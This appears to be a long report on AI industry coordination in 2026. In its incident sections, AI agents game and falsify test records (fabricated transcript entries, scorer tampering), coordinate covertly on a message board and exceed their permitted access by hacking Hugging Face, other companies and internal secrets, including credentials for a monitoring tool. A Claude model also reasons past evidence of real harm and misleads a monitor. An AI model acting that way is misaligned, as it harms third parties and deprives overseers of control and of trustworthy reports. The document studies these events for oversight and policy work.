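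She was right about universal adoption, since the Forum's practices are voluntary even for its six members and many important developers are outside it. Devlin's concern still stands too, because the companies that judge what counts as a shared risk also sell the product. By late 2026 leading companies were discussing a new industry body.

The members had not agreed on a baseline for measuring risk. In its report on thresholds, the Forum compared two approaches. A company can hold every model to a fixed standard, such as the level of risk in 2023, but it may fall behind less careful rivals. Or it can measure only the risk its model adds to what already exists, which leads to "risk creep". If six companies each release ten models, and each release raises the total risk by 1%, the total ends up about 82% higher, even though no single release looks alarming.

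In 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model, before safeguards. Meta counted only outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, did not already make possible. By Meta's measure, once one careless company released a dangerous model, a second model with the same abilities would add no new outcomes. The Forum left the question open, but suggested that each company could promise to be at least as strict as the industry's current standard and share enough about its safeguards for others to check.

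## July to September 2026: AI agents break out of tests and attack outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the next seven weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Until then, the case for AI companies slowing down together had rested mostly on forecasts and laboratory experiments. People disagreed about whether the incidents showed that the AI was dangerous or that the companies had been careless.

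### What OpenAI was testing

Two reports published on 26 August describe what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI wrote one, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates their investigation covered and could remove non-public information. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material because there was so much of it. They found no sign that it had misled them but could not rule this out.

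The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent gets a target program and one flaw to exploit, and it proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of secret data from the target. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them without the safeguards that customers' versions have. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

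Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent with days to work on an impossible task has little to do except look for a way to cheat.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. During training, agents began leaving notes for one another there. The first, on 12 May, asked for a missing file. By 26 May some agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

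On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop it. The run continued until the agents' traffic crashed the service late on 4 July. OpenAI then took the service offline, replaced it with a clean copy and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not know at the time that the agents had built a message board, or why this mattered.

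### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents built a new board within two days. On the evening of 8 July one agent with an impossible task left a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large budget gave out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but produce information for the rest.

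Most of this work was an attempt to cheat. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without attacking their targets. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. They spent days trying to defeat this check, although OpenAI's version didn't include it and they could have passed by handing in the flags. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the grading, and falsify the records of what they had done.

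The agents had some success in falsifying the records. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples they found were small tests, and they saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier entries. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the two reports cover different records.

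The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. Agents searched there for information about the scorer and, in some cases, for solutions to their tasks. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in, about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained the equivalent of administrator control over one group of servers, and copied four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets and a database, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered had failed, but this hardly mattered because the agents could try so many approaches.

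Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. "Task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Agents occasionally acted on ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because this would be manipulating a real person. But a search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

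### How it ended

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and they did not resist. Some reasoned that the servers were down for maintenance and waited for them to come back.

When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Meanwhile, the agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal systems. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that same monitoring tool. Staff began shutting down the tests at 17:37.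 On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the following day.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the warnings that OpenAI missed, and this emphasis seems right. OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access about six weeks before the attack, and on 27 June its staff knew which test was responsible. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

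### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three incidents the next day. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, which its first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

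| Claude model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on, in all four runs |
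| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used one victim's credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped on its own |

All four were exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Each run involved a single agent and lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done.

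Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that on 5 August Meta said one of its models had also hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. According to a source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and it changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, the company it had hired to run the test, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Irregular had also built the environments in which Anthropic's models went wrong.

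### How close these cases came to a serious loss of control

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases with the five conditions for a serious loss of control. Less is known about Meta's case, though its model clearly had access to real systems.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capable enough | Enough to break into a well-defended company, but not to keep going once it locked them out | Enough to break into poorly protected systems with basic techniques |
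| Pursues something unintended | Yes, on and off from May to 19 July, about ten weeks | Partly. The models stuck to the assigned exercise but did real harm, for up to 34 hours |
| Access to real systems | Yes, to the internet for about 12 days from 8 July and to Hugging Face's servers for about two | Yes, during each run |
| Nobody notices in time | Yes at OpenAI, for over a week after the breach, but Hugging Face noticed within days | Yes, for about three months after the earliest of the first three incidents and seven after the January one |
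| Nobody can stop it | No. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests within six hours of the alert | Unknown, because the runs ended before anyone at Anthropic noticed |

None of these cases meets the international panel's definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The Hugging Face incident probably meets the EU's definition, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the incident looks like a deviation, the mildest category.

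The damage stayed small because someone could still stop OpenAI's agents, but the margin of safety was narrower than the table suggests. Investigators could not explain why the coordinating agents stopped, and the victim locked out the rest before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. For almost three hours on 19 July, agents also had credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm. Agents trying to avoid humans, rather than to fool an automated scorer, might have used those credentials to hide.

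### Misalignment or negligence

Some people saw these incidents mainly as evidence of misalignment. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. The worry is that agents that attack outsiders to pass a test would do far more damage if they were better at hacking and avoiding detection.

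Others attributed the incidents to badly run tests. Sen. Blunt Rochester's office (2026) told Meta that misconfigurations were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and called for federal testing standards. *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, raised "potential negligence" at Anthropic. Lawmakers also pressed OpenAI about a report that monitoring systems had been off during some earlier tests, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observed that both companies' models seemed focused on their assigned tests rather than pursuing goals of their own.

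How much companies need to coordinate depends on which reading is right. If the problem was careless testing, each company has its own good reasons to fix it and can do most of that alone, perhaps with a common standard for contractors. If the problem was that nobody yet knows how to train models not to behave this way, better containment is only a temporary fix, and the case for slowing down together is much stronger.

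Anthropic initially took the first view. In July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On 24 August, in reply to questions from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, it wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes. Casar (2026) answered on 2 September that this was insufficient. He pointed out that Mythos 5 had correctly reasoned that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and had then reasoned its way out of that conclusion.

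By then Anthropic had already begun to retreat. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. Its fuller assessment in September identified these as biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

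The main reason for the change was a set of experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had made an honest mistake, better evidence should have changed its behaviour sooner.

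Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which read it and accepted that the environment was simulated. This is a problem for the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep models' reasoning readable, because a monitor that reads the reasoning may catch a model that plans to do harm but can miss one that has wrongly concluded that its actions are harmless.

Anthropic's incidents would not have happened without the misconfiguration, but it can't explain every case. In one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions. At OpenAI, the agents broke out of an environment that the company had tried to seal.

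### Was the Hugging Face attack an outlier?

OpenAI accepted that its models were misaligned but described the attack as "an outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages from other agents. Its evidence only partly supports this. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during training, as had, to some extent, attempts to probe systems beyond the task. The training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the message board, so the problem could grow as companies build agents for longer tasks.

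In a later test, OpenAI's model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it had the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. More advanced models therefore do not necessarily misbehave more often, but 30% is still high, and a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves.

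It is harder to tell how much the messages from other agents mattered. Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when most agents joined. Agents could have more than one reason, and 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check the AI's sorting in detail.

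Most of the agents therefore seem to have joined the attack to beat the test, although they learned from other agents that it was possible. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for a few hours took part, but they had similar tasks and training, so many might have cheated anyway. Seeing others attack may also have made some more willing to join, as it seems to have done for the agent that wrote "peers doing it". If so, the messages look less like rare bad luck, because OpenAI trains its models to work together.

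One incident in a test without the usual safeguards can't show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. A business that runs a few monitored agents on solvable tasks probably faces much less risk than a developer that gives impossible tasks to thousands of agents.

### Why one company's incident changed what its rivals said

OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look for similar problems. Anthropic's own monitoring had missed its incidents for months, and the two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed them either. OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and if they had told Anthropic then, it could have started its search about two months sooner. The Frontier Model Forum wants the sharing of near misses like this to be mainly voluntary.

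Rivals also found it hard to treat the breach as OpenAI's problem alone, because they ran similar tests on similar models, and Anthropic and Meta had used the same contractor. Anthropic tried at first, pointing out in a July post that it had found its incidents itself, that its models had gone through an open connection rather than breaking out, and that its newest model had stopped. Those differences were real, but they mattered less after Anthropic decided that its models were misaligned too.

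Disclosing an incident also became less damaging to a company's reputation. A company that is alone in admitting that its model attacked an outside party looks uniquely careless, but Meta could describe its incident as similar to ones that other companies had already reported. Staying silent became riskier at the same time, because Congress was writing to all three companies. In September Casar asked whether Anthropic would hold back training as OpenAI had done, using one company's pause as a standard for judging another.

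The race models suggest a further reason. In the two-company game, a company pauses if it thinks the danger is high enough and is confident that its rival will pause too. Unlike a private warning to one company, a public incident changes several companies' views of the danger at once, and each can see that the others have received the same news. The effect is limited because most of the direct harm fell on Hugging Face and other outsiders, and in the game a company counts only the harm it bears itself.

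In July, Anthropic wrote that better controls on testing and continued work on alignment gave it "cautious optimism", but on 31 August it urged AI companies to agree quickly on a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". By then, several proposals for such a mechanism had cited the Hugging Face incident.

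## June to September 2026: proposals to slow down together

The first of these proposals came almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident and was based on a different worry, that AI would soon build its own successors.

### The argument from recursive self-improvement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, begins its case with the company's own figures. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

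People at Anthropic still decide which problems matter and which results to trust, and a sceptic could call this the hard part. Favaro and Clark replied that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never develops good research judgement, staff could set the direction and leave the rest to Claude, and research would still accelerate.

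They also expected its judgement to improve. Anthropic picked moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and showed them to its models. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

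Models that build their successors might pass on their faults. Today's models occasionally misbehave, and Favaro and Clark wrote that this could become more frequent and less understood over successive generations, until people lose control. As an invented example, if a model sabotages one task in 1,000 and each generation does so 50% more often than the last, the rate after five generations would be about one in 130. Staff would have a fair chance of catching this if the generations were a year apart, but a much smaller one if they were weeks apart.

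Favaro and Clark also thought the opposite was possible, and that well-aligned models might find safety methods that people had missed. The argument depends on whether faults grow or shrink from one generation to the next. There is no direct evidence on this because no AI system yet builds its successor alone. Anthropic's newer models misbehaved less than Mythos 5 in the company's simulated tests, but people supervised their training.

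Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to take that option if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". A verifiable pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. They would also need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark thought a pause by one lab alone would do little except change who was in front.

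In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Its June offer to slow down together with them was part of the same policy, which is how a company in the middle range of the two-company game should behave. The offer did not require Anthropic to slow down at the time, because it depended on verification systems that nobody had built, though Anthropic promised to work on them.

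Readers abroad took Anthropic's proposal as a stronger demand than it was. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, described it as a call for the major labs to slow down or pause. It noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* was more accurate in calling the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control.

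OpenAI agreed about the danger but not about who should act. In December 2025 it had written that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, later said the company's position was that democratic processes, rather than individual labs, should decide the pace of progress. The principle is reasonable because the public bears most of the risk, but it also let OpenAI continue until a government told it to stop.

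### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition was putting pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi stressed that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

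On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 entries, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to an early count that thezvi quoted, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers on LinkedIn. Almost nobody from xAI seems to have signed.

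The 70 comments that signatories left, which akrolsmir also saved, reveal how much they disagreed about:

- **Urgency.** David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song of Meta, whose evaluation work includes the test that OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on, called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need.
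- **Who should act.** John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed with reservations because he opposed regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.
- **China.** Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that a geopolitical arms race was the larger threat. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had indicated a desire to work together on safety.
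- **Power.** Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work out of sight.

The organisers could gather all these people because they asked for so little. The 2023 extinction statement worked in much the same way, though this letter made a specific request. Schulman and Jeff Klingner of Google thought the letter could also give each company more reason to expect its rivals to go along, by showing people at every lab that people at the other labs want the option to slow down too. The race models support this if the danger is in the middle range.

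Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, although OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman was less guarded on a podcast, where he said, according to Axios, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself. In August the think tank IFP turned the letter's request into recommendations that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them.

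### Lawmakers, a resignation and Amodei's plan

Other proposals went further than the letter. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body in July. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for Washington. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would verify it. The five lawmakers, who had sponsored laws in New York, Illinois and California, thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI was moving faster than governments could. They did not want it to replace legislation, and they did not suggest what the limits should be.

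A few days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly quit the industry. According to ynet's Hebrew report *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק*, he accused the companies of racing towards superhuman AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives, and said none of them was behaving responsibly. He did not think existing models posed that danger but believed later ones could by the end of the decade. Coxon had also signed the July letter. His warning spread far more widely than the lawmakers' statement.

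Four days after the resignation, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and a drastic acceleration of AI progress since roughly the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing part in building AI. By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He did not mean halting training. His plan had three steps, which could overlap.

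**Embedded evaluators.** Each company would give a team of outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and much the same permissions as internal risk teams, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would check whether the company followed the practices it claimed to, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.

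Suppose Northgate, the invented company from earlier examples, promises that no untested model will write its training code. An assessor with a company laptop can look up which model wrote what, while one who only visits before each release has to take Northgate's word. The evaluators could also publish their findings without the company editing them, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*. This is a clear improvement on METR's pilot earlier in the year, which let companies redact information about themselves. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies.

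Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. The proposal included capability checkpoints. For example, once a model could escape or get around common methods of containment, it would need certification before its developer went further. Amodei wanted laws to back this up but thought companies should start on standards voluntarily, because legislation is slow. Some of the limits would need a government exemption from competition law.

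**Global coordination.** The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, at four rising levels:

1. Both sides ban AI assistance for biological weapons.
2. They test powerful models before release for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks.
3. They agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement. Amodei's precedent was SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles.
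4. They pause development altogether, which Amodei considered unlikely because nobody could easily verify it.

The order fits the race models. Neither government gains much by letting its AI models help terrorists make a virus, so an agreement at the first level would need little enforcement. A government that skipped the tests at the second level would gain a little time. At the third and fourth levels, a government that cheated secretly could gain a decisive lead, so each side would need to be confident it could catch the other.

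### Who supported the plan and who refused

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei within a day, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft over the same weekend. Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips the race depends on, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay.

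Although two companies had promised the first step, nobody had promised to slow down. ynet pointed out that Amodei did not name any launch that Anthropic would delay. The company had released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, objected to the companies' part in the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but did not want the industry to police itself. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

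This is largely right about a company that wants to cheat, but evaluators could help even without penalties. In the repeated two-company game, an agreement is easier to sustain when cheating is detected sooner, and evaluators who published quickly would speed up detection. They could do nothing about a company that refused to admit them, or one that thought it was about to gain an unbeatable lead.

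The White House rejected the idea. Within three days of the essay, President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express columnist who reported this in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* responded with economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Trump also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In Roussel and colleagues' model, this corresponds to the maximum advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

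Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized the plan, calling it an attempt to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei had made that reading easy. In the same essay, he backed tighter limits on chip exports to China and wrote that pacing required democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

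Neither refusal ruled out all cooperation. That month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help with the first two levels of Amodei's list, though it would not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who must agree | What they would limit | What triggers the limit | Who checks | What follows a breach |
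|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Frontier labs in several countries | Frontier development | Left to negotiation | Systems that nobody has built | Anthropic's offer would lapse |
| Employees' letter, July | Governments, starting with the US | Nothing yet | A later decision | Tools that nobody has built | Not stated |
| Bores and colleagues, September | All frontier labs | The pace of capability gains | Immediate, until safety work is ahead | Independent third parties | Not stated |
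| Amodei, step one | Each company, or governments by law | Nothing directly | Immediate at Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators can publish it |
| Amodei, step two | Companies in democracies, with government support | The rate of unchecked progress | A model reaches a capability checkpoint | Outside evaluators | Bad publicity, or penalties if there is a law |
| Amodei, step three | The US, its allies and China | From help with weapons up to all development | Left to negotiation | Unresolved | Left to negotiation |

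Step two is the only one of these proposals under which the invented company Northgate would know that it had to stop and get approval if its model Heron could break out of its containment. Alaga and Schuett worked out this kind of trigger in more detail in 2023, including what similar companies should do when one company's model fails. Amodei's main addition was a way to see what is happening inside the companies.

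### Counting chips and measuring speed

An agreement on the pace of AI development needs a way to measure that pace. The easiest quantity to count is training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model. A training run on 50,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, takes about 4 × 10²⁶ calculations over 90 days. An inspector with the chip records and electricity bills could roughly check that total.

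Verifying limits on AI training is harder than counting weapons. Anthropic noted that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs have many other uses, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. The chips used to train a model, for example, are also used to run it for customers. A columnist in The New Indian Express compared the problem to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground because other countries could not detect those from a distance. By that logic, an AI agreement can cover only what the parties can detect.

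A cap on compute would also become less effective over time. If researchers make algorithms three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap would be equivalent to one with three times the compute after one year and nine times after two. AI that does research would speed up these gains, so the cap would be least useful in the situation that worried Favaro and Clark. Amodei conceded that limits on inputs might be "gameable".

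A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would address the real concern, but there is no agreed way to measure that speed. Anthropic's own figures differ enormously:

| What Anthropic measured | Gain | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Output with AI, as 130 research staff estimated it in March | 4 times (median) | Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower |
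| Speed of a small training program after Claude's changes | 52 times | One narrow task with a fixed goal |

None of these is the speed at which AI is improving AI. If writing code takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes the coding 8 times faster, the project still needs 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56, of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Anthropic had already run into this limit, because staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

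Measuring the pace of the whole project would avoid this problem but create another. The limit concerns how much AI speeds up a company, and nobody can observe how fast the company would have gone without AI. Progress also depends on money, chips and luck. Anthropic's safety framework sets the danger line at double the pace, while OpenAI's sets it at five times. If a treaty set the limit at double speed, Northgate could report 1.8 times and a rival's analysts could estimate 2.5 times, both using defensible methods.

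Negotiators might do better to limit something they can observe. Companies could agree that a model above some capability will not do research unless a human approves each experiment. Embedded evaluators could check this from a company's logs. Amodei's checkpoints also depend on what a model can do. But a model that recognises a test might hide an ability, and there would be no evaluators inside a company or country that stayed out of the agreement. From outside, as the New Indian Express columnist put it, a data centre training a model's successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes.

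### Developers outside the agreement

The most common objection to slowing down is that other developers will not. If the leading American companies hold back, a Chinese company could overtake them, and so could a developer that publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One such developer could undo much of what the others gained by waiting. Favaro and Clark accepted the point, writing that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

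Amodei proposed slowing down while widening the United States' lead over China. He wanted the United States to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling, close off remote access to data centres abroad, and prevent model theft and unauthorised distillation. He argued that a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. Anthropic had similarly argued in an earlier post that safety talks with China were most likely to succeed if the United States kept its advantage in computing power.

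The New Indian Express columnist replied with Roussel and colleagues' model of two states racing for superintelligence. In the case they call Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races, and this ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The model does support that, but it also supports Amodei to some extent. With a winner-takes-all prize and the leader pausing, the formulas give these results for two sizes of lead:

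| | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard's chance of winning if it races | 38% | 8% |
| Chance that its racing causes a disaster | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| How bad a disaster must be, relative to the value of winning, before the laggard prefers to pause | 3.6 times | 4.1 times |

In the model, doubling the lead makes the laggard slightly more eager to race, because it runs a smaller risk of causing the disaster itself. But its racing does much less harm, and the leader is far enough ahead to pause. Export controls might therefore improve safety without an agreement. The model leaves out how the laggard reacts to the controls. A Global Times columnist gave an idea of that reaction, complaining that Amodei had spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Sharing such data might change China's view of the danger.

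Other replies question how much weight the objection deserves. Alberto thought two American companies were so far ahead that the West could keep its lead despite a slowdown. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but argued that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asked how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Developers who learn partly by copying the leading companies' models would also have less to copy if those companies slowed down.

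These replies work for a slowdown of months, but they get weaker the longer it lasts because a lead is finite. They also barely address the case of a developer that reaches recursive self-improvement by its own route.

### Stopping altogether

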